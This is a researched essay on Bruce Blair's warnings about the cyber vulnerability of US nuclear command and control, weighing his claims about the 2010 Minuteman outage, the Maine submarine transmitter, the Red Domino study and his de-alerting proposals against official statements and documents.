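# Bruce Blair's warnings on the cyber vulnerability of nuclear command and control

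## Bruce Blair and how an American launch order works

Bruce G. Blair (1947–2020) was an American scholar of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links that a government uses to order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. He began his career as an Air Force launch officer and spent the rest of his working life studying how the missiles might be launched by mistake. In his last years, most visibly in a New York Times op-ed of March 2017, he warned that hackers might block an American nuclear launch, set one off, or show a president an attack that was not happening. These warnings are hard to judge without the argument they extend, which Blair had been making since the 1980s, about quick launch and fragile communications.

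### A launch officer turned scholar

Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' obituary *Bruce G. Blair, Acclaimed Expert on the Risks of Nuclear War, Dies* (2020). In an underground post near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, he was directly responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and served as backup for forty more. He then took a support job with the airborne command posts, aircraft that could launch the same missiles if the posts on the ground failed. He later worked at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, which published his *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). The National Security Archive (2020), which collects declassified government records, called both books classics in the field. In 2008 he co-founded Global Zero, a movement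 to eliminate nuclear weapons, and in 2013 he joined Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

In the 1980s, Blair directed a review of command and control for the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. When the agency sent his draft to the Pentagon for a secrecy check, officials seized every copy, and the report never appeared. The episode shaped his reputation for the rest of his career. His Princeton colleague Frank von Hippel (2023), in *Bruce Blair*, compared the effect to the prestige that "Banned in Boston" once gave a film. The seizure shows that the Pentagon thought the findings were sensitive, but not that they were right.

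### The older thesis

Official accounts of the Cold War held that each superpower could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and that this kept both of them careful. Blair rejected this claim in *Mad Fiction* (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. He argued that a small number of warheads could have killed either side's leaders or cut them off from their forces. A government that expects to lose its ability to give orders has a strong reason to give them early. Planners therefore relied on launch on warning, or firing missiles on reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. The decision to launch then rests on sensor data alone, so an error in the data can start a war.

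Some of the people who ran the system agreed with much of this. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". According to a Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but should not have to.

Defenders of quick launch reply that certain retaliation makes a first strike pointless, and Blair granted that speed had this value. Von Hippel, who shared Blair's aims, raises a different objection, that submarines at sea can survive an attack and carry more than enough warheads to answer it, so there is no need to hurry the land-based missiles. Blair also wanted to rely on submarines, but he did not think their survival was enough. Submarines can't deter an attack if they can't receive orders. "If command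 and control fails, nothing else matters," he wrote with Sleight and Foley in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (2018).

The false alarms were real, but Blair's accounts of them were not always consistent. He said Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him about a night in 1979 when callers reported first 220 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. As Brzezinski prepared to call the president, another caller told him it was a false alarm. Blair blamed a defective computer chip, but in *Mad Fiction* he had traced the 1979 alarm to a forgotten tape that simulated a Soviet attack, so he may have confused two alarms. According to Blair, none of the Cold War false alarms reached a president, which counts in favor of the crews who caught them.

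### From detection to launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a president would order a launch under attack. Knight-Boyle interviewed former officials but also relied on Blair for several steps, so her agreement with him is only partly independent.

The sequence begins when the early-warning system, a network of satellites, radars and computers, reports an apparent attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the Pentagon's war room, to NORAD (the joint American and Canadian warning command) and to Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Radars then look for the same missiles using a different physical principle, but they may not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes after launch.

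According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary judgment on whether North America is under attack. With so little time, they may have to base that judgment on satellite data alone. Crews often have to dismiss detections that are not missile launches. Borja (2019), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, cites ground controllers who count about 8,000 infrared events a year, of which only about 200 are missile launches.

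If the threat looks serious, officers convene an emergency conference by secure link. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the conference normally brings in increasingly senior people until it reaches the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably call the president immediately. Blair wrote, without naming a source, that in exercises and real incidents the call often failed to reach key advisers in time and sometimes left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

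The head of Strategic Command then describes the options, in as little as thirty seconds by Blair's account. The president may pick a prepared plan, ask for a new one, or wait. Nobody else has to consent. To confirm the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code verifies the president's identity but does not launch weapons by itself.

The war room turns the decision into a message of about 150 characters that specifies the war plan and launch time and includes the codes that unlock the missiles and authenticate the order. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their safe, enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the appointed time. Nobody can recall a missile once it has launched. Blair estimated that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's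 order, and that submarines would need about fifteen.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair gave a range of three to six minutes in his 2017 op-ed. In *Strengthening Checks*, he wrote of six minutes or less, and only for "some high-threat situations". In a story carried by The Japan Times, he allowed at most ten minutes for a decision to fire the land-based missiles at Russia. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of less than ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, quotes one of at most twelve.

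The estimates vary partly with the kind of attack assumed. Blair put a missile's flight time at fifteen minutes from a nearby submarine and thirty from the far side of the world. A 1975 RAND report, also in the National Security Archive's collection, found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes, and three for the warning crews, from a fifteen-minute flight leaves five minutes for reaching the president, the briefing and the decision. A thirty-minute flight leaves twenty. Blair's lower figures therefore seem to fit a submarine attack, and his ten-minute figure an attack from Russian soil.

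### Fifty missiles and five crews

The Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles, the American land-based intercontinental missile, in underground silos. A squadron has fifty missiles and five launch control centers, the underground posts where two-officer crews monitor the missiles and can launch them. Buried cables connect the centers to the silos and to one another. Each crew has primary charge of about ten missiles but can take over the squadron's other missiles if an attack or a breakdown puts a neighboring center out of service.

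The crews launch by vote. If two of the five crews turn their keys, the squadron's missiles launch, even if the other six officers refuse. Blair added in *Mad Fiction* that a single crew's vote will also launch them, but only after a delay of at least thirty minutes, and only if no other surviving crew vetoes it. The backup is airborne launch control, which lets an aircraft send launch commands to the missiles by radio. Borja explains that the ground centers block airborne commands as long as they are working, which became important when a squadron in Wyoming lost contact with all its missiles in 2010.

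Most of this duplication serves positive control, the assurance that the weapons will fire when the president orders it. Negative control is the assurance that they will not fire without that order. Unlock codes show how the two can conflict. If only distant command centers hold the codes, a rogue crew cannot fire its missiles. But if an attack destroys those centers before anyone sends the codes, loyal crews cannot fire either. Blair and colleagues counted about eight centers able to release the codes and judged that the crews would be "nearly paralyzed" without them.

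### The dispute over eight zeros

Blair's best-known claim from his own service was that until 1977 the unlocking panel in every Minuteman launch center had to show eight zeros before a launch. By his account, every crew knew this code, so the lock kept nobody out. The Air Force answered in a 2014 document prepared for Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile.

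Blair (2015) replied with documents on March 1 of that year. An unclassified 1973 manual contains the instruction to leave the panel's switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist of the time includes a step for a crew member to turn the unlocking switch but none for dialing in a code. A revised manual from March 1978 adds the dialing step. Blair also quoted the declassified 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles. The command wanted to let one officer sleep on duty and planned to make that safe by "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centers.

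This evidence is strong on the point that matters most for safety. If the command had to remove the code in 1977, the crews had until then held everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The evidence is a little weaker on the zeros, because a setting for "normal conditions" might describe peacetime only. The conclusion that the zeros stayed in place during a launch rests on the missing checklist step and on the memory of Blair and, he said, thousands of other former crew members. A year earlier, Blair had written instead that crews before 1977 needed no unlock code at all, though the two versions are equivalent in practice.

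Outsiders can follow this dispute because manuals and an official history are available to them. They have much less information about the cyber claims. President Obama ordered a study of the land-based missiles' cyber vulnerability in 2010, and Borja notes that its conclusions remain classified.

### Three kinds of cyber harm

By 2014 Blair had extended his older argument to computers, and he credited Schlosser with raising the concern. He wrote in *Mad Fiction* that missiles on high alert fire when they receive a short stream of computer signals, and that keeping them on high alert exposes command and control to cyberattack. Such an attack could do harm in three ways.

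A blocked launch is a failure of positive control. The president gives a valid order, but it does not reach the crews or the missiles, or they cannot act on it. Faulty equipment can have the same effect as an intruder, so an outage alone is not enough to identify its cause.

An unauthorized launch, in which missiles fire without a presidential order, is a failure of negative control. It could happen if someone imitated the order. In *Strengthening Checks*, Blair warned of a growing danger that intruders could generate fake presidential commands and the codes to authenticate them. Borja's review of the public evidence is more reserved. She lists no weakness that would by itself let an attacker retarget and launch a missile, and she credits both layered security and secrecy for that.

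Both kinds of control may work perfectly when a warning is false or corrupted. The president is genuine, the codes match and the crews do their duty, but the attack does not exist. An intruder might cause this by spoofing, or feeding a system false data that it accepts as real. Blair and colleagues were particularly concerned about intruders who corrupt or delete warning data, because a president would use it to learn the size and targets of an attack. Unlock codes and two-officer crews do not protect against bad data, so someone has to notice the error, and launch on warning leaves only minutes to do so.

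## The naval transmitter breach and the 2010 missile outage (1990s to 2013)

Blair based his cyber warnings mainly on two episodes. In the 1990s, by his account, the Pentagon found that outsiders could have taken over a radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines. In October 2010, crews at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with fifty missiles for about 45 minutes. Almost everything public about the transmitter comes from Blair, but internal records, telephone transcripts and official statements describe the outage in detail.

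### The transmitter in Maine

Blair's best-known account of the breach is in the March 2017 op-ed, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*. He wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon uncovered a "firewall breach", a hole in the barrier between a protected network and the outside. Hackers could have used it to gain control of the transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that submarine crews would accept a launch order that came "out of the blue" only if they could verify it through a second source. Blair said he had learned of the discovery from interviews with military officials, whom he did not name.

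Despite the word "breach", Blair was describing a weakness that investigators found. He did not say that anyone had ever used it.

Blair had been telling the story since at least 2003. In April of that year, Blair (2003) wrote in *Hair-Trigger Nukes Risk Catastrophic Terrorism* about a Pentagon investigation "several years ago". It had found that terrorists might be able to enter the Navy's communications network through an electronic back door, take control of radio towers such as the one in Cutler, Maine, and send a launch order to Trident submarines, which carry the Navy's long-range nuclear missiles. Blair (2004) gave much the same account in *Aren't hair-trigger nuclear missiles a target for terrorists?* and credited it to a past Pentagon review. He repeated it that September in a Washington Post article, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation republished as *The Wrong Deterrence*. In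 that article, he wrote that crews would now reject "certain types of firing orders" that they would once have carried out immediately.

Each version of Blair's account describes a hidden way into the network, a fake order, and new instructions for the crews. Only the 2017 version mentions a second source. The consistency suggests that Blair did not embellish the story much over the years, but his repeating it does not independently confirm it.

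In one version of his account, *Primed and ready* (2007), Blair named the investigators as the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction, a detail outsiders can check. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, had set up the committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador. Its task included assessing the vulnerabilities of the nuclear command system, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). It took briefings from experts outside the government and used red teams, groups that act as attackers. Such a committee could well have found the weakness Blair described.

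NTI also found at least one public statement indicating that the Pentagon took steps to clarify its procedures for Emergency Action Messages, which carry launch orders. This fits Blair's claim about new instructions for submarine crews. However, large parts of the committee's report remain classified, and NTI's summary of the rest does not mention the Maine transmitter, hackers or a second source. The summary therefore supports the background to Blair's account and perhaps its outcome, but not the discovery.

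The dates do not match well either. The committee reported in 1992, but Blair wrote in his op-ed that the discovery came in the mid-1990s. He may have been thinking of the repairs, which took years. The committee had also considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and secondary sources cited by NTI indicate that the Navy finished adding them to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. Blair may also have misremembered the date or heard about a different review.

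Blair also did not explain how an intruder would have obtained the authentication codes for a launch order. Control of a transmitter would let an intruder broadcast a message, but crews also check the order's codes. Blair implied that a fake order would have passed this check, since he wrote that crews would previously have obeyed it at once. An insider might have supplied the codes. In *Primed and ready*, Blair acknowledged that judging such weaknesses was "highly complex", particularly when analysts made different assumptions about insiders. Without knowing how an intruder could have obtained the codes, readers cannot tell whether the Navy had been close to a disaster or had corrected one weak safeguard among several.

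### The night of October 23, 2010

Shortly before two in the morning on October 23, 2010, a lieutenant at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, near Cheyenne, called a remote command center for help. Fifty Minuteman III missiles had lost contact with their launch crews, and he said they had "no idea what's happening right now". At 3:17 an officer woke a colonel to brief him, first assuring him that nothing had launched and nobody was dead. VICE News reconstructed these calls in April 2017 from transcripts, emails and internal reports. Jules Zacher, a Philadelphia lawyer who campaigns for openness about nuclear weapons, had published the records.

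The missiles all belonged to the 319th squadron and made up a third of the 150 at Warren. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an official release, gave the base's total as 450, but that was the size of the whole American force at the time.

A loose circuit card caused the outage. About ten hours earlier, a maintenance worker had installed the new card in a launch center's Weapons System Processor, a computer that monitors the missiles. Either the worker had not pushed the card in properly or vibration had loosened it, leaving a gap of a sixteenth of an inch at the connection.

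The squadron's five centers took turns using a shared communication channel, so a loose card in one center could affect all fifty missiles. Borja explains that the faulty computer jammed the channel, which kept all the centers from exchanging messages with the missiles. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, a spokesman for Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, told Cronk that one center "didn't wait to take its turn". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the result was like fifty people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews could not use their ability to take over one another's missiles because all five centers had lost the same channel.

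The crews' screens listed the missiles as "down". Security cameras showed that they were still in their silos, though guards needed several hours to inspect all the sites in person. The crews had isolated the fault after about 45 minutes. They switched all fifty missiles to one center and then reconnected the other centers, except for one that stayed offline for study.

The Air Force had seen this kind of failure before. On June 5, 1998, and again on August 28, it briefly lost the ability to monitor an entire squadron while workers installed new circuit cards. Thomas said similar problems had occurred in the late 1990s at Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota, the other two Minuteman bases. Investigators in 1998 blamed a loose card in the same type of computer. They recommended a better procedure for installing the cards and a study of possible changes to the hardware.

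The Air Force never carried out some of these recommendations. In its report on the 2010 outage, which Borja quotes, it admitted that the measures "may have been successful in preventing" the failure or at least making it shorter and less severe. In 2011 it spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect a jammed line, software updates, and hardware to hold the cards in place and let workers check them.

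The strongest criticism the outage supports is that the Air Force had known about the fault for twelve years, which does not depend on hackers. The outage also shows that a failure in one computer could cut off a whole squadron. An intruder who reached that computer might have been able to do the same, but the outage does not show that an outsider could have reached it.

### The block on airborne commands

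The outage also weakened negative control. The ground centers normally send continuous signals that block launch commands from the backup aircraft. The block ends when the signals stop so that the aircraft can still launch the missiles after an attack, but a jammed line also stops the signals and lifts the block.

For most of an hour, the missiles could have responded to a launch command sent from the air. Borja writes that if someone had successfully imitated and broadcast that command, the crews could not have prevented a launch.

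The condition in this sentence would have been hard to meet. The crews had lost one safeguard, but an intruder would still have needed a convincing copy of the airborne command, and Borja cites no evidence that anyone had one. The intruder would also have needed to know about the outage while it lasted, or to have caused it. Thomas said there had never been any danger of an unauthorized launch. He was probably right about that night, because investigators found no sign of tampering. But his statement leaves out that an ordinary fault had removed a protection against unauthorized launch, which is the point that matters for later policy.

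### Launchable or not

On October 27, the Associated Press (2010) reported the Air Force's statement that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Blair contradicted this the same day in NBC News' *Glitch disrupts Air Force nuke communications*, saying that the fifty missiles were "not launchable" from the ground centers and that the airborne backup "was not in position to launch them". If an order had come during those 45 minutes, the military would have had to carry out its war plan without the missiles.

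The disagreement seems to be about the aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes the first press report, by Marc Ambinder of The Atlantic, whose sources said that the missiles were still technically launchable but that only an airborne command post could control them. The official release also named the airborne center as the backup in a real attack. An aircraft on the ground or far from Wyoming would have needed time to get into position, and neither Blair nor the Air Force spokesmen said where it was or how long this would have taken. If Blair was right about its position, the Air Force's claim was true only in the sense that the missiles could have been ready later, which is a serious qualification for missiles whose main purpose is to launch within minutes.

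The official reassurance had another weakness. An aircraft could have launched the missiles only because the ground crews were no longer blocking its commands. The Air Force's ability to launch when ordered (positive control) therefore relied on the same open channel that had reduced its ability to prevent an unauthorized launch (negative control).

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, agreed that the missiles had not been ready to launch at a moment's notice but argued that this made no difference to national security. It was answering Republicans who had reportedly cited the outage as a reason to reject New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia then before the Senate. An unnamed administration official told Ambinder that making too much of the incident "would be to sensationalize it". The approaching vote gave the administration a reason to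 play the incident down and the treaty's opponents a reason to play it up.

### Blair's two accounts of the outage

Blair sounded calm about the outage in October 2010. He told NBC News that five computers had fallen out of sync and that the Air Force had a standard checklist for this rare event. The crews had to shut down and restart their machines, which took about 45 minutes. He said the process was "kind of hair-raising and delicate but always works".

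In his 2017 op-ed, Blair called the 2010 outage "a harrowing scene". The missiles had "mysteriously disappeared" from the crews' monitors, and for all the crews knew, someone had started a countdown to launch. He asked whether a hacker had found an electronic back door, then wrote a few lines later that the Air Force had quickly traced the problem to an improperly installed circuit card and fixed it.

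Blair's tone had already changed by November 11, 2010, well before the 2017 account. By then he had published an article in Time magazine asking whether terrorists could launch American missiles. On the crews' state of mind, the 2017 account is closer than the 2010 one to the records that Zacher published. Those records show that the crews were confused, and one colonel wrote in an email that "the weapon system was kicking our butt", which is hard to reconcile with a routine restart from a checklist.

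Blair's account is less reliable on the mood in Washington. He wrote that apprehension "rippled all the way to the White House". According to Ambinder, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff learned of the outage immediately and briefed the secretary of defense. But the Associated Press reported that the White House was briefed on Tuesday morning, three days after the missiles had come back. Officials there may well have worried about what the outage implied, but if they first heard of it then, they could not have been wondering during those 45 minutes whether a launch was under way.

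### Red Domino

The study that President Obama ordered after the outage examined whether someone could hack into the nuclear arsenal and launch an attack. The investigators finished their report, code-named Red Domino, on December 11, 2011. All 88 pages are still classified, and Zacher's organization has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the report.

Blair wrote in his op-ed that, according to officials who took part, the investigators had found deficiencies. One, he wrote, was that the Minuteman silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' flight guidance systems, disabling the missiles for the days or weeks that repairs would take. He did not say that the investigators had found a way to launch the missiles.

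Lieutenant General James Kowalski, the head of Global Strike Command, was more reassuring. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*, he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that a newly completed study of Minuteman's cyber vulnerabilities had concluded it was "an invulnerable system" against attempts to break into its command and control. He added that some supporting systems might be vulnerable and that his command had "already taken measures to close those gaps".

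The magazine does not name the study, but it was very probably Red Domino. Kowalski said it had taken about a year, which fits an inquiry that began after the outage and ended in December 2011. If so, he testified in early 2012.

Blair and Kowalski contradict each other less than they appear to. Kowalski used "invulnerable" only about attempts to get into command and control. A connection with another purpose at the silo could have belonged to one of the supporting systems he mentioned, and a hacker might have used it to disable the guidance without gaining access to the launch commands. Blair also wrote that the connections "could have allowed" an attack, which is consistent with Kowalski's statement that the command had since closed the gaps.

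Blair and Kowalski still differ on how much the weakness mattered. Kowalski's assurance was narrower than it sounds, because a missile without guidance cannot carry out a president's order, however secure the command links are. A flaw in a supporting system can therefore defeat positive control. But Kowalski said only that supporting systems might be vulnerable, which is much weaker than Blair's claim that hackers could have disabled missiles for weeks.

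Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who helped write Red Domino, disputed Blair more directly. "Everything came back clean," he told VICE News, and "we really didn't find anything". Morris has the advantage of being a named participant, while Blair relied on unnamed officials. But Morris's statement also fits poorly with Kowalski's, since a command that found nothing would have had no gaps to close. Perhaps Morris meant that the team found nothing major, but it would be strange to say that if the team had found a way to disable missiles for weeks.

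VICE News describes the Minuteman system as completely air-gapped, meaning that its network has no physical connection to the internet, but Blair said that the silos did have internet connections. Both could be correct if the connections belonged to separate equipment at the silos. Blair's account would then require a path from that equipment to the guidance system, and he did not describe one. Without the report itself, his claim remains a specific allegation from unnamed sources, with partial support from Kowalski and a flat denial from Morris.

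### The rest of the nuclear force

Even an air gap would not have ruled out an intrusion. Borja gives two examples. In 2008 the Pentagon found a computer worm on its secret and top-secret networks. An authorized user had probably introduced it by plugging in an infected USB drive. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had disrupted centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's computers were air-gapped.

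Red Domino had covered only the land-based missiles. In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, revealed in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* that the rest of the nuclear arsenal had not yet had a full cyber inspection. The United States had therefore not fully verified that its nuclear networks could withstand an attack like Stuxnet. According to a New York Times story carried by WRAL, the board also raised the possibility that advanced adversaries, led by Russia and China, would use cyberweapons to neutralize American weapons systems before any battle.

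The board's finding limits what Kowalski's testimony can prove. He had told the senators that his command had also checked its other systems, including the bombers, and was "pretty confident" about them, but the board did not regard such checks as a full inspection. His command was also not responsible for the submarines, which carry their own missiles and depend on the Navy's transmitters for their orders. The submarine force had still not had a full cyber inspection two decades after the Navy's repairs in the 1990s.

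## Blair's published case and his remedies (2015 to 2020)

From 2015, Blair presented cyberattack as a new reason for an old proposal to make nuclear missiles slower to launch. He made this case through a Global Zero commission in 2015, in the 2017 New York Times op-ed, and in a 2018 plan for a much smaller American arsenal. His proposals grew more detailed over those years, but he still framed much of the cyber danger as questions.

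### The Cartwright commission

In April 2015 Global Zero published a report by its Commission on Nuclear Risk Reduction. General James Cartwright, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who had once overseen the American nuclear arsenal, chaired the commission. Its members were former generals, admirals, defense ministers and security experts from twelve countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, according to Global Zero's *Former Commander of U.S. Nuclear Forces and International Military Experts*. Blair was due to present the report with Cartwright at the United Nations on April 30, and Borja lists Blair as its author.

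The commission raised the cyber danger in a series of questions, quoted in Futter's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016). Could intruders spoof the early-warning networks into reporting an attack, so that a government overreacted? Could they get past firewalls and air gaps and send launch orders to the crews, or even to the weapons? What if an insider gave them passwords to the launch circuits? Might they obtain critical codes by hacking?

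The commission was much more definite about remedies. According to Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert*, it proposed that the United States and Russia immediately agree to give up launch on warning. They would take 20 percent of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year and all of them within ten. A later agreement would commit every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons off high alert. SecurityWeek's *End ‘Hair-Trigger’ Alert for US, Russian Nukes* reports that the commission counted nearly 1,800 warheads ready to launch at a moment's notice. The commission wanted a launch to take 24 to 72 hours instead. Such physical or procedural changes are called de-alerting.

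The case for these proposals did not depend on the answers to the cyber questions. The commission's list of risks also included computer errors, accidental detonations, false warnings and rushed decisions. NTI board members endorsed the call to end prompt launch without mentioning hackers.

### The op-ed, claim by claim

In his op-ed of March 14, 2017, Blair described the temptation to use cyberattacks against North Korea's missiles, then argued that American forces were vulnerable too. His argument, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, combines documented events, claims from unnamed officials and open questions.

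The claim that hackers could have disabled Minuteman missiles comes from the unnamed officials, and Morris, who helped write Red Domino, disputed it.

Blair asked whether a foreign agent could launch another country's missiles against a third country, and answered, "We don't know." But he stated as fact that missiles sent the code to fire are "indifferent about the code's source". This is less alarming than it sounds, because any system that recognizes orders by their codes will accept orders from anyone who has the codes, so its security depends on keeping them secret.

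Deaile and Mauroni (2015), two analysts at an Air Force research center, had already answered the commission on this point in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, writing that encryption makes it "impossible to duplicate an actual message". That is reasonable as long as nobody steals the codes, but the commission had asked whether a hacker or an insider might steal them. In a statement of December 14, 2015, which Borja cites, the State Department partly answered that question by saying that the president's authorization code exists only in physical form and not on any computer. A remote hacker could not steal such a code. But an intruder who imitated the war room's message to the crews would need the unlock and authentication codes instead, which the statement does not cover.

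On insiders, Deaile and Mauroni replied that no single person knows all the codes and that every step requires two people. These safeguards work well against an officer who wants to start a war, but less well against a technician who lets malicious software into a network, perhaps unknowingly. Borja judges that insider help, intentional or not, greatly lowers the barriers to an attack.

Blair wrote, without citing a source, that the United States buys much of its nuclear hardware and software from commercial suppliers, and that critical networks use these products even though they could contain malicious software. He blamed weak control over the supply chain, the sequence of design, manufacture, purchase and maintenance through which a component reaches a weapon system.

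Some of the best public evidence for this claim appeared after the op-ed. Borja cites a heavily redacted 2018 report in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that three Air Force Space Command programs had not followed certain procedures for reducing supply chain risk. One of them runs the infrared warning satellites, and another supplies terminals that carry nuclear orders by satellite. Such lapses in checking could let an infected part through, but the finding is not evidence that one got through. Blair and colleagues went further in their own 2018 report, writing that it was "not unusual" to discover contaminated components. They referred readers to Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* but described no case.

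Borja also writes that the nuclear arsenal has traditionally used parts designed in-house, and she treats commercial parts mainly as a risk of modernization. Blair may have been thinking more of the warning and communication networks than of the missiles. His warning seems to apply better to the replacement missiles the Air Force was planning than to the ones it had in 2017.

### What a false warning looks like

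Blair also asked whether hackers could set off a launch by corrupting early-warning data. He called this "an especially grave concern" because a president would have only minutes to respond. He cited no such intrusion, but accidents have produced false warnings several times, including on June 3, 1980, when officers recognized the alarm as false.

Computers at NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the links. These messages had the same form as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. That night a 46-cent chip failed, and twos replaced some of the zeros. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the messages reported two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The president's emergency command aircraft taxied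 into position near Washington, and the Pacific Command's own airborne command post took off, for reasons that are still unclear.

The error was easy to notice. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Officers convened a conference, checked the raw data from the warning sensors and found no launches. NORAD left its computers in the same configuration, and the error came back three days later.

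Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that some unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert. He trusted "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, to prevent anything irreversible. The Stanford professor Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same people might have reacted more dangerously if the earlier false alert had come during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

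This alarm may also explain Blair's inconsistent accounts of the call to Brzezinski. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, when simulated attack data entered the live system, but the Arms Control Association, a Washington policy group, dates it to June 3, 1980. The defective chip in one of Blair's versions is a detail from the 1980 alarm.

A deliberate deception might lack the oddities that made officers suspicious in 1980, because a competent intruder would try to keep the numbers steady and the command posts in agreement. The check against raw data would still expose an intruder who had reached only the computers that relay messages, where the chip failed, but not one who had corrupted the sensor data.

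The remaining safeguard would be comparing satellite data with radar data. RAND notes that this does not prevent false alarms that start outside both systems, as in 1980, or that come from events that appear genuine on both. An intruder trying to deceive both would have to corrupt two separate systems in matching ways, which would be far harder than causing an error in one. But until the radars can detect a missile, the crews may have only satellite data. Waiting for the radars would protect a president from falsified satellite data, but launch on warning discourages waiting.

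According to Borja, documents released in 2016 revealed cybersecurity concerns about the satellite system and showed that testers had never completed their vulnerability assessments or penetration tests, which are attempts to break in. Officials therefore had limited grounds for ruling out a successful intrusion, though the incomplete testing does not prove that one was possible.

### How many warnings there are

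The yearly count of 8,000 infrared events and 200 missile launches averages about 22 events a day and a launch roughly every two days. The totals have probably risen since. The Air Force tracked 8,000 events in 2014 but had already passed 7,000 by August 2015, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a page by the Washington research institute CSIS. An Air Force colonel later gave Air & Space Forces Magazine figures of over 300 missile events and over 10,000 events in all.

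Borja describes most of these events as false alarms, which makes them sound more dangerous than they are. CSIS attributes the growth in events to the satellites' expanding use for detecting things other than missiles, which means many of the events are detections the Air Force wants. The figures measure how much the system has to sort, not how often anyone mistook an event for an attack.

In the 2018 report, Blair and colleagues wrote that the spread of missile testing over the previous decade had "on multiple occasions" led officers to notify a president of an ambiguous threat. By Blair's account, no false alarm during the Cold War had reached a president. They cited only an earlier article by Blair, so the claim rests on his authority.

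### The 2018 plan

*The End of Nuclear Warfighting* was Blair's fullest statement of his remedies. He and his coauthors wanted the United States to keep nuclear weapons only to deter a nuclear attack, and to stop planning to destroy other countries' nuclear forces. Five new submarines would carry 640 warheads, with 40 bombers in reserve. The Air Force would retire all 400 Minuteman missiles by 2028 and cancel their replacement.

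Under this plan, modernization money would go to command and control before any new weapon. A country that promises to fire only after absorbing an attack must be able to send orders after that attack, which is harder than sending them before it. Blair and colleagues wrote that the network had not had a comprehensive update in about three decades, and they wanted a single official with a real budget to run it. Test results support their concern. Borja reports that in 2015 tests of the new satellite terminals, some emergency messages did not arrive and others arrived corrupted, with no intruder involved.

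The plan gives two reasons for retiring the silo missiles. They are vulnerable to attack, so a president would feel pressure to use them early, and their communication links might let hackers in. About 30,000 miles of underground cable connect the missiles to their launch centers, and antennas connect them to the airborne launch posts. Blair and colleagues called both "potential access points" for hackers, though they did not describe any known way in. Retiring the missiles would also eliminate the cables and antennas. Of Blair's remedies, this one would most clearly remove a possible entry point.

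But retirement would leave the country dependent on submarines. Blair and his coauthors admitted that the main radio link to the submarines relies on a couple of fixed antennas, backed up by several aircraft, and that an enemy could attack or jam it. Blair's story about the Maine transmitter concerned the same kind of link. The plan is therefore safer than the existing force only if the government also carries out the communications work that Blair put first.

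His advice on commercial parts has a similar difficulty. The 2018 report recommends replacing expensive satellites that take years to build with cheap systems that have plenty of backups and are assembled from "readily available commercial components." Blair had warned that such products might contain malicious software. The report acknowledges the problem and calls for a "quantum-leap improvement" in screening, but it does not explain how to achieve it.

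### What de-alerting can and cannot do

The 2018 report proposed several ways to make a launch take 24 to 72 hours. Maintenance crews could enter each silo and switch off the launch circuit, so that someone would have to return to switch it back on before the missile could fire. The Air Force could also store warheads away from the missiles. Submarines would patrol under looser requirements, as British ones already do. The commission had wanted a joint agreement with Russia, but by 2018 Blair believed the United States could safely take all its weapons off alert even if Russia did not.

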